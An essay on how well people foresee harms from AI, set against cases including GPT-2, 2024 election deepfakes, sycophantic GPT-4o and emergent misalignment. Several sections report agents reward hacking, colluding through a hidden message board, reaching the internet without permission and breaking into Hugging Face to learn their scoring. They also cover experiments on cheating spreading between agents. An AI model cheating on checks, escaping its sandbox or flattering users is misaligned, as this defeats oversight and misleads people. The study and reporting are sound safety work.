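During the 2010s, researchers warned that a program trained on past decisions would learn the prejudices behind them. If a bank's staff had unfairly turned down people from certain neighbourhoods, a model trained on their records would do the same, and faster. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar treats these warnings as a success for anticipatory ethics. He thinks the harm so far has been smaller than someone who knew the research might have feared. He credits researchers who showed the danger early, proposed ways to reduce it, and argued against using systems that nobody could fix.

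This is plausible, but Lazar does not measure the effect, and nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been without the warnings. Companies might have adopted the software slowly anyway, and many countries already banned discrimination in hiring and lending. Some harm may also go uncounted, because rejected applicants rarely learn that a model was involved. The warnings also did not reach everyone. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model, with nationality as an input, to help choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

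Better evidence comes from software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found error rates between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women, and below 1% for lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 2% and 17%. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. The companies that had faced public criticism did better than the two that had not, which suggests the criticism helped.

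But Buolamwini and Gebru measured a fault in products already on sale. Their audit shows that companies fix a defect when someone publishes it. Lazar makes a stronger claim about warnings of harms that have not happened yet.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to impersonate others and to produce fake news, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released a small version immediately, a medium one in May, a large one in August and the full model in November.

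The misuse that OpenAI imagined for GPT-2 was feasible, but hardly anyone seems to have attempted it by the time the full model was released. With that release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of its partners, had confirmed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release it.

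OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably doesn't explain why the trouble it feared didn't occur. Several outside researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET, and the full version has been public since that November without causing such trouble. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

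Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended GPT-2's release as a precedent for handling riskier models. Five years later, in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back wryly at technologists who had made "some very confident claims". Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's comparison with financial markets, where you can be right about what will happen but are unlikely to get the timing right. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

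The warning was wrong about GPT-2, but later models can write convincing phishing emails. The consultancy Global Advisors (2026) reports that Clark also admitted his team had anticipated many malicious uses but missed what he came to see as the most disruptive effect, a flood of low-grade text from people who just wanted to make money and had no particular wish to harm anyone.

### The elections of 2024

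After ChatGPT appeared, with dozens of countries due to vote in 2024, some commentators predicted that synthetic text, pictures and voices would wreck democratic institutions. Lazar calls these predictions premature and blames them on technological determinism, the habit of predicting a technology's social effects from its technical properties alone.

The available figures support him. Meta reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

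Some people did what the commentators had imagined. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The following month, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in automated calls were illegal unless the recipient had agreed to be called.

The forecasters were right that people would make such fakes but wrong about how much they would matter. To change an election result, a fake has to reach people who believe it and would otherwise have voted differently, and making fakes cheaper doesn't help much with either. However, this evidence is about 2024 and is a poor basis for assuming that no later system could be more persuasive.

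### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

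Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI had not switched on the check that the agents were worried about. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so some of the finer detail may be wrong.

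Safety researchers had long worried about reward hacking, sandbox escapes and collusion between AI systems, all of which featured in the Hugging Face incident. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it back to a well-known example from a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets without ever finishing the race.

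The news site The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. METR studied the internal agents of four of these companies in February and March 2026. According to a summary on URIBurner, the report's main finding was that these agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, and had both reasons and openings to do so, but could not have protected them well against being shut down. Some of the foresight about the break-in therefore came from collecting data, not from imagination.

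No published warning seems to have described the form the incident took, with hundreds of agents stuck on faulty exam questions working together to attack an unrelated company for clues about the marking. As in negligence law, whether the harm was foreseen depends a lot on how broadly you describe it. The prediction that agents would cheat on tests was old and accurate, but it would not have led Hugging Face to expect an attack.

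A more detailed forecast might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI missed warning signs that its own staff and tools had picked up. In late May, an OpenAI team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation need not stop. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the system that hosted the message board, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the response did not know about the board, and by 8 July the agents had made another. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

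The company knew about this kind of harm in general, but the staff on duty did not recognise it when they saw it starting. A made-up story about agents leaving each other notes might have helped them more than another general warning about misalignment.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

OpenAI found that the agents' messages had influenced other agents' behaviour, though it is hard to tell how much from the incident alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been easy to persuade.

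*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, who received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

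These are some of the results, from several of the experiments:

| What the agent had to go on | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A record of teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid predicted from research on people that approval would encourage copying, and it did. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents who saw them still cheated, which someone designing such a system would probably not have expected. One harmless-looking sentence also had a surprisingly large effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and were not told this.

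In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, one planted cheat was enough to make cheating spread. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, so the cheating did not always carry over. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

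Vaid measured misbehaviour spreading between AI systems, another kind of harm that people had foreseen. The details would have been hard to guess, and they differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results don't show how often misbehaviour starts to spread in ordinary use.

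### The update that flattered everyone

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday the 27th the company had noticed a problem, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

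OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a probable cause. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding good answers, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

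This harm was foreseeable. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and outside researchers had written papers about it. But none of the tests that the company ran before a release measured it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but people in a small public trial liked it, and OpenAI gave their opinion more weight. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery.

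Few of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover "unknown knowns" such as sycophancy. The company already knew about sycophancy, and adding a test for it would have helped more than trying to imagine new risks.

OpenAI does describe one surprise. Flattery was a familiar fault, but more people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and the company had not made this use a main concern. Flattery matters much more when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage than when they are choosing a font.

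### Bad code and bad advice

The best example of a real surprise is a result that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, without telling the model that the code was unsafe. As they expected, it then wrote unsafe code. But it also told people that AI should enslave humans, and suggested dangerous activities to users who said they were bored. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

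Betley called it "a totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The team had been studying how well models can describe themselves, and asked this one to rate its own alignment with human values. It gave itself 40 out of 100. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. The researchers then tried harmless questions, and the model gave the alarming answers. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The model might have passed a standard safety test, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

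Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the respondents rated the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Asking beforehand was useful because people who already know a result tend to think they would have guessed it. The survey is still a weaker test of foresight than a forecast, because respondents judged results presented to them, whereas a developer would have had to think of the possibility unprompted.

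Anyone who had always said that training would have strange side effects could claim to have foreseen this one, but only because that prediction covers almost any odd result. It would not have led anyone to check a coding model's views on dictators.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is predictable after all. Before any harmful training, they compared each of six models' internal activity when reading the training material with its activity when reading each of 822 test questions. After the training, the questions closest to the training material drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean the answers became less harmful in exact order of distance. The correlation was close to zero for the original models.

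So a researcher in 2024 could in principle have worked out which questions would get the worst answers. But they would first have had to suspect that training on bad code could affect answers about anything else, and that idea seems to have been missing. The correlation also somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues report it for the layer of each model where it was strongest, though they found the pattern in many layers.

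*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how robust the effect is. In its experiments, a few examples of good behaviour initially seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, and the paper suggests that quirks of the training data and the tests may explain some of the effect. If so, the researchers who were surprised by the result were partly right to be surprised.

### What researchers write when asked

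The largest collection of imagined harms from AI is probably the impact statements from NeurIPS 2020, which accepted about 1,900 papers. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues found that researchers wrote about topics such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues gathered the whole year's statements into a dataset and looked at who was willing to discuss harms as well as benefits. Neither group set out to check whether anything in the statements came true.

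One of the papers accepted that year introduced GPT-3. Its discussion of misuse mentioned disinformation, phishing and students getting essays written for them, two years before ChatGPT made the last of these a daily problem for teachers. The paper also covered bias and energy use, but not people confiding in a chatbot and being flattered by it. This is a respectable result, but the paper is famous, and a fair test would also have to score the other 1,900 or so.

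Newer studies mostly evaluate imagined risks by asking for opinions instead of checking them against events. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, 290 experts could judge whether a risk sounded likely or novel, but a risk that sounds likely may never happen. One product in that study, the chatbot companion, is already widely used, so researchers could now compare the risks imagined for it with reported incidents.

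The same paper cites construal level theory, a psychological theory that may explain some of the pattern in these cases. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that seem distant in time or uncertain. Someone going on holiday next week thinks about the bus to the airport, but if the holiday is ten years away, they think about somewhere warm. Warnings about future AI would therefore tend to be general, even when they come from well-informed people.

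### Telling a prevented harm from a false alarm

Programmers who fixed the millennium bug have had to put up with people saying that nothing happened. Jonas's defence of alarmists gave no way to tell a warning that prevented harm from one that was wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much a quiet outcome should change your mind. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a warning is right, meaning that the harm would certainly have happened by now if nobody had acted. Somebody takes a precaution that would stop the harm with probability *s*, and nothing happens. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the warning was right is now *s* ÷ (1 + *s*):

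| Chance that the precaution would have worked (*s*) | Chance that the warning was right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% |

When a predicted harm doesn't occur, the warning was wrong if people did nothing useful to prevent it. But if they took a precaution that was sure to work, they can't tell whether the warning was right, and the chance that it was stays at 50%.

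GPT-2 is near the top of the table because nobody was withholding the model after November 2019, so the lack of trouble counts heavily against the warning about it. Discriminatory machine learning is further down because many researchers, companies and regulators acted on the warnings. The 2024 elections are in between. Regulators and technology companies took some precautions, but anyone could still make a fake at home.

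A comparison group gives much better evidence. Raji and Buolamwini had one in the two companies that the first audit had not covered. Because the agents' teams were artificial, Vaid could run the experiments both with and without a warning from an honest agent. When agents could see one cheat and got no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. After one warning, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Nobody can rerun an election or a stock market this way, but a company could give a new safeguard to half of its customers first, provided the harm is mild enough for the other half to bear.

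Companies can also count the requests their safeguards block. If a filter blocks a thousand requests for help with phishing, people are trying to phish, as feared. The count does not show how many would have succeeded or how many went elsewhere, but it would at least show whether people have any interest in causing a particular harm, which was the main uncertainty about GPT-2.

### Kinds of harm and particular harms

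In most of these cases, somebody had predicted the kind of harm. People expected biased models, fake text and voices, cheating agents and flattering chatbots, and all of these appeared. The main exception is emergent misalignment, since most of the researchers in the survey seem to have found that kind of result surprising. People were much less accurate about the details, misjudging how soon GPT-2's dangers would come, how much deepfakes would matter, and who would produce the junk text.

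People do seem to foresee kinds of harm better than particular harms, but the evidence is weak. Part of this pattern would appear regardless of skill, because a broad prediction is more likely to come true than a narrow one. To show skill at foreseeing kinds of harm, someone would have to count the imagined kinds that never occurred, and nobody has done so. These cases are also few and famous, and the people who classified them already knew how they ended.

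Good evidence would need a dated list of imagined harms, each precise enough to score, and judges who had no part in writing it. The 2022 capability forecasts roughly met this standard, but they mostly predicted what AI would be able to do rather than what harm it would cause. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like also made checkable predictions, and Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls them "frighteningly accurate". But people went back to that essay partly because it had turned out well, and similar essays that turned out badly have attracted fewer interviews.

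If the pattern is real, developers should not take the details of a warning too literally. Before July 2026, someone at OpenAI might have imagined agents cheating by stealing the answers to a test, and locked up the answers. This would not have stopped agents that already had what they needed to answer the questions but were worried about how they would be marked. Cutting off the agents' internet access and having someone on duty to stop the test when they began passing messages would have helped in either case.

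## Objections to speculating about future risks, and the replies

People seem to foresee kinds of harm better than particular harms, so a developer might wonder whether detailed stories about the future are worth writing. Some critics think these stories are worse than useless, because they mislead people about what is likely and draw attention away from harms AI is already causing.

### How "if" becomes "then"

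In the early 2000s, nanotechnology, which works with matter a few billionths of a metre across, led some ethicists to debate thought-reading implants and endless life. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused them of starting with something that might become possible, then quietly dropping the "might" to conclude that its consequences needed attention now.

Nordmann gives ageing as an example. If doctors could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. If we drop the "if", anyone who doubts the research today seems to be an accomplice to murder, however slim its chances of success. Nordmann adds that ethical concern is a limited resource. While ethicists debated imaginary implants, doctors were already treating tremors and depression with electrodes that could change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. Nordmann thought the electrodes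 deserved the attention more.

Nordmann contrasts this with the response to global warming. People first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

Some of this criticism applies directly to capability caution. In 2006, eleven years before the Asilomar principles, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and concluded that people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that this argument reverses the burden of proof, much as creationists do when they demand absolute proof of evolution, and that it asks people to study the consequences of something "incredible".

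Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's criticism to AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers put figures on the danger, and one argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look precise, and they note that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics that any such AI would depend on. They conclude that these fears are mostly "wishful worries", a historian's phrase for problems that would be nicer to have than the real ones.

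Nordmann is right that "not impossible" is a poor reason to do anything, for the reasons Hansson gave about mere possibilities. But Bostrom only asked people to consider human-level AI, and that example supports Nordmann's objection less well now that few people would call it incredible.

Another of Nordmann's examples has aged in a more mixed way. Paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at this rate they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw no trend that led there. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman communicate at 62 words a minute, against about 160 in ordinary conversation. The workshop was too optimistic about the date, but patients got much further than Nordmann seems to have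 expected. (The implant picks up attempts to speak rather than thoughts, which Nordmann would want noted.)

The best reply to Nordmann is to keep treating the scenario as hypothetical. Office workers hold fire drills without believing that the building is on fire. A developer can likewise write down what would fail if its assistant could do a day's work, and record separately how likely that is. Nordmann's own test for global warming also helps, because it separates trends that people can verify, such as the growth in the length of tasks that AI can finish, from stories about machines that become conscious and hate us.

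*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can also bring out neglected values, offer new ways to frame a problem and let people raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Even Nordmann accepts far-fetched scenarios as a way for people to think about themselves, as long as nobody mistakes the scenarios for foresight.

Bareis and colleagues also accept speculation if it starts from solid premises. They offer good questions for judging it, such as whether an argument switches halfway from existing AI to some vaguer superintelligence, and whether its author gains from the attention. But they also want authors to include constraints, which people can come to treat as fixed limits. For example, they cite with approval the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that chips are getting harder to improve, which should slow AI down. That is a fair reason to doubt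 a forecast of explosive growth, but a hospital should not rely on it for safety.

Their sample also leaves out the books, blogs and company reports where, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place. The review is therefore better evidence about academic journals than about the people who test models.

### Speculation as advertising

Warning that a product might take over the world also promotes it as remarkable. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes a technology industry that routinely overpromises, helped by research institutes close to business that spread its speculations and a press eager to sensationalize them. Bareis and colleagues add that AI companies are certain to get attention when they warn that AI may escape control. On this view, ethicists who take the warnings seriously give the companies free publicity.

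Capability caution looks especially vulnerable to this complaint, because Conn's gloss that "there are no upper limits" would make a good slogan for a company seeking investors.

Seth Lazar replies, in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a claim about what would follow *if* AI gained some ability cannot plausibly add to the hype. This is too confident, because reporters and investors routinely drop the "if", as Nordmann argued. Lazar is more convincing when he says that dismissing measured progress as hype does not refute it, and that an accurate description may sometimes sound exaggerated.

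Who profits from a warning also matters less than critics think. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* suggested that the spectre of all-powerful AI helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre CSER, replies that attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm are normal in any organisation, and that good safety procedures filter out such attacks unless they bear on whether the advice is credible.

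The claim that talk of catastrophe weakens regulation also fits badly with what happened in California. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction, helped draft SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Perhaps the companies wanted the talk without the regulation, but the talk still led to a bill that they had to fight.

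Speculation about what an AI system may soon be able to do can also serve as advertising. A developer can reduce this problem by pairing each speculation with a safeguard, which makes the statement less useful for selling the product. For example, a developer that warns that its assistant may soon be able to break into a bank could add that it has taken away the assistant's passwords for that reason.

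### Weld's worry about distraction

The computer scientist Dan Weld accepted No. 19 but feared it would distract people, and he explained why in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. He was "a little bit torn" about signing the list, partly because it did not rank the principles by importance. He thought No. 19 implied that superhuman general intelligence was an immediate danger. He worried much more about job losses, and about terrorists programming an AI to kill people, than about an AI deciding to do so by itself.

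Weld also thought that a system's power to act matters more than its intelligence. In 2012, a faulty automated trading system at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. AlphaGo was far more intelligent but could not hurt anybody. So Weld wanted more work on constraining the systems that people were already giving power to act, though he also applauded research on general intelligence.

Weld reads more into No. 19 than it contains, since it doesn't specify when superhuman AI will arrive. His own example of terrorism also depends on the principle, because a terrorist can use AI to kill millions only if the AI is capable enough to help. Anyone who assumed a low limit on AI capabilities would dismiss that worry along with the one about machines turning on us. But Weld is right that people at a conference about the far future may overlook simpler safeguards, such as a working off switch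 on a trading program.

Häggström answers the general charge that AI safety (work on extreme risks) takes attention from AI ethics (work on present harms such as bias). If total attention is fixed, one field can gain only when the other loses, but concern about extreme risks may increase the total. Suppose ethics gets 80 of 100 units of attention. If the total grows to 150 and ethics' share falls to 60%, ethics gets 90 units. Its supporters could truthfully complain that their share had shrunk, even though they had more attention than before.

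Whether this happens is an empirical question. Häggström cites an early study which found that ethics had gained attention and resources after the publicity about extinction in spring 2023, though so much else happened that year that nobody can be sure of the cause. Häggström, who mostly works on the safety side, also argues that calls for the other camp to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists.

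Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, provide better evidence. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

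The headlines about catastrophe worked, in that they raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
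| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. Only the rise of 0.18 remained significant, and it goes against the distraction theory. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051), so it was worth testing again. The larger June study found a small rise instead. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for that rise, which makes a real fall of 0.42 look unlikely.

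Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. This fits the findings of Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction does not worry people enough to draw attention away from these subjects, at least among the public.

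The experiments measured what people thought straight after reading five headlines. They don't show how legislatures divide their time or funders their research budgets over several years, where the competition is more direct. A safety team of ten people cannot use the same hours to test a model for both bias and hacking. Lazar's claim that the complaint about limited attention is "wrong on every level" goes too far for a team like that.

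But the team can choose work that serves both purposes. A complete record of an agent's actions helps investigators whether the agent treated some applicants unfairly or tried to copy itself. Price makes a similar point about government, which has to regulate both kinds of risk anyway, and adds that early decisions about a technology can limit what people can do about it later.

### Whose fears count

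A fair number of people object more to who wrote the Asilomar principles than to what the principles say. The Future of Life Institute says the 2017 meeting aimed to discern "the AI community's shared vision", and it invited leaders from universities and industry. Weld enjoyed meeting economists and lawyers there, but nobody claims that the attendees represented the people who would lose their jobs to AI or have a computer judge their loan applications.

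Blue and Hogan compare the meeting with the one molecular biologists held in 1975. They think both show the limits of letting scientists and industry regulate themselves. They argue that the 2017 process promoted longtermism, which puts great moral weight on the far future, while restricting public involvement and strengthening industry's control over the rules.

The earlier meeting does have some of these faults. Roughly 140 people attended, most of them biologists, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda to concentrate on laboratory safety. But the biologists accepted real limits on their own work, whereas nobody at the 2017 meeting had to stop doing anything. The biologists had paused some experiments the year before they met, and at Asilomar they matched levels of containment to the estimated danger of each type of experiment. The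 American government issued rules based on their advice in 1976.

The public later joined the biologists' debate. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents, none of them specialists, studied the question for several months. Some scientists expected a disaster. The residents recommended letting the work continue with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

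One signatory of the 2017 list told the Future of Life Institute that the list was "something like a meta-analysis" of proposals from other groups. This is a weak defence, because a summary of experts' writing still contains only what experts thought of. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that a list written by the public would have put more weight on jobs and misinformation.

A better defence is that a fear can be right even if few people share it. Price describes the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Roger Boisjoly and four fellow engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets argued for hours that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials were "appalled" at the advice, managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. A vote of everyone involved in the launch might well have overruled the engineers too.

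Small groups are therefore worth hearing when they raise an alarm, but they are less reliable when they judge a list of dangers complete. The engineers knew about the seals, just as the clerk who scheduled operations would have known about the heart patients. The complaint about participation is a good reason to let many more people add to the list, but not to remove what is already there.

Principle 19 itself holds up fairly well against this objection, because it isn't tied to a particular fear. Nurses who worry that an AI will do more than its makers expect can appeal to it as easily as philosophers who worry about extinction.

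### Recovering from what nobody foresaw

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted that listing future dangers would help much. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he distinguished anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. He argued that most predicted dangers never arrive, and that preventing them all uses up money and skill that people will need for the ones nobody predicted. He thought anticipation made sense for well-understood dangers but preferred resilience when uncertainty is high, as it is with AI.

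Suppose a company faces ten equally likely disasters that would all cost the same, and it has thought of only three. It can afford either to prevent those three completely or to buy backups and spare equipment that would halve the damage from any of the ten. Prevention would cut the expected loss by 30%. The backups and spare equipment would cut it by 50%, and the company wouldn't need to know what the other seven disasters are.

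Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend resilience for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly even when inventions come quickly. This leaves time to notice problems and respond. They prefer strengthening society's general defences to restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because they think that concentration creates single points of failure. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

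Lazar accepts that some uses of AI will spread slowly but thinks it can move from the laboratory to the public faster than most earlier inventions. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, a new method for predicting ad clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. Now a new model needs only a software update to reach users. OpenAI's flattering version of ChatGPT illustrates both sides of the disagreement, since it spread almost at once but the company withdrew it within days.

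But recovery is not always possible. Price notes that the space shuttle had no crew recovery system, so losing the vehicle meant losing everyone in it. The space programme was resilient, since NASA learned a great deal from the *Challenger* accident and flew again in 1988, but the crew died. Wildavsky accepted that parts of a system must sometimes fail for the whole to learn. This is tolerable when the part is a website and harder to accept when it is a heart patient, but it makes no sense when the part is the human race.

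In the example of the ten disasters, if nobody can repair the damage afterwards, the backups save nothing, while preventing three disasters still removes 30% of the expected loss. Anticipation is then the better strategy, even though it misses most of the dangers. The same reasoning applies to smaller irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

Resilience also takes more foresight than Wildavsky's contrast suggests. People who buy lifeboats before a voyage need not predict an iceberg, but they do have to imagine that the ship could sink. Likewise, a company that is sure its model can't escape has no reason to practise shutting it down. A developer who wants to be resilient therefore still needs capability caution, and people seem to be good enough at imagining kinds of harm to make use of it.

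### When Lazar thinks anticipation is worthwhile

Lazar looks for a position between unlimited speculation and waiting to see what happens. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he starts from the fact that some technologies may do serious harm before anyone can develop a remedy, so people have to design against the harm in advance. He thinks this is especially worthwhile in fields where four conditions hold:

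- Technical progress is rapid.
- The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be short.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have ways to influence those outcomes beforehand.

Lazar considers the first and third conditions clearly met for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second. On the fourth, Lazar compares AI with human cloning, where ethicists could advise on whether to allow the work but could not adjust the process to suit human values. The designers of an AI agent can change how it behaves, and their choices will depend on which problems they expect. They can also choose what to build, so Lazar wants ethicists to imagine good uses as well as bad ones.

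Lazar picks an ability that today's systems might plausibly gain, looks at the society in which people would use it, and asks which features would make good or bad outcomes more likely. He does not try to predict how the world will turn out. AI agents, for example, might stall for years because they are too unreliable, learn to use a computer about as well as a competent person, or become far better than people at everything. Without knowing which will happen, Lazar can still point out that capable agents would tend to concentrate power further in an economy dominated by a few large technology platforms, although other forces could outweigh this tendency.

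Conditional claims let people work together when they disagree about the future. Suppose two colleagues disagree about whether AI agents will be able to keep a small firm's accounts unsupervised within two years. One puts the chance at 10% and the other at 80%. They may still agree that if agents can do it, there is an even chance that most owners will stop checking the books. They can then work together on a monthly reminder for owners to check them.

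But the colleagues' original disagreement returns when they have to decide how much to spend on the problem, because one puts the chance of unchecked books arising in this way at 5% and the other at 40%. Lazar's method identifies hazards but doesn't rank them. A company with a limited budget still has to forecast, or find precautions cheap enough that both colleagues would approve them.

### The technological horizon

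Lazar's other restriction is to look no further ahead than the "technological horizon", the boundary of the possible worlds that we can reasonably understand from what we know now about AI and our social, political and economic institutions. If ethicists imagine a purely hypothetical machine, almost nothing limits their speculation, and they have no way to influence the machine's design. If they also imagine a completely different society around it, the possibilities multiply again.

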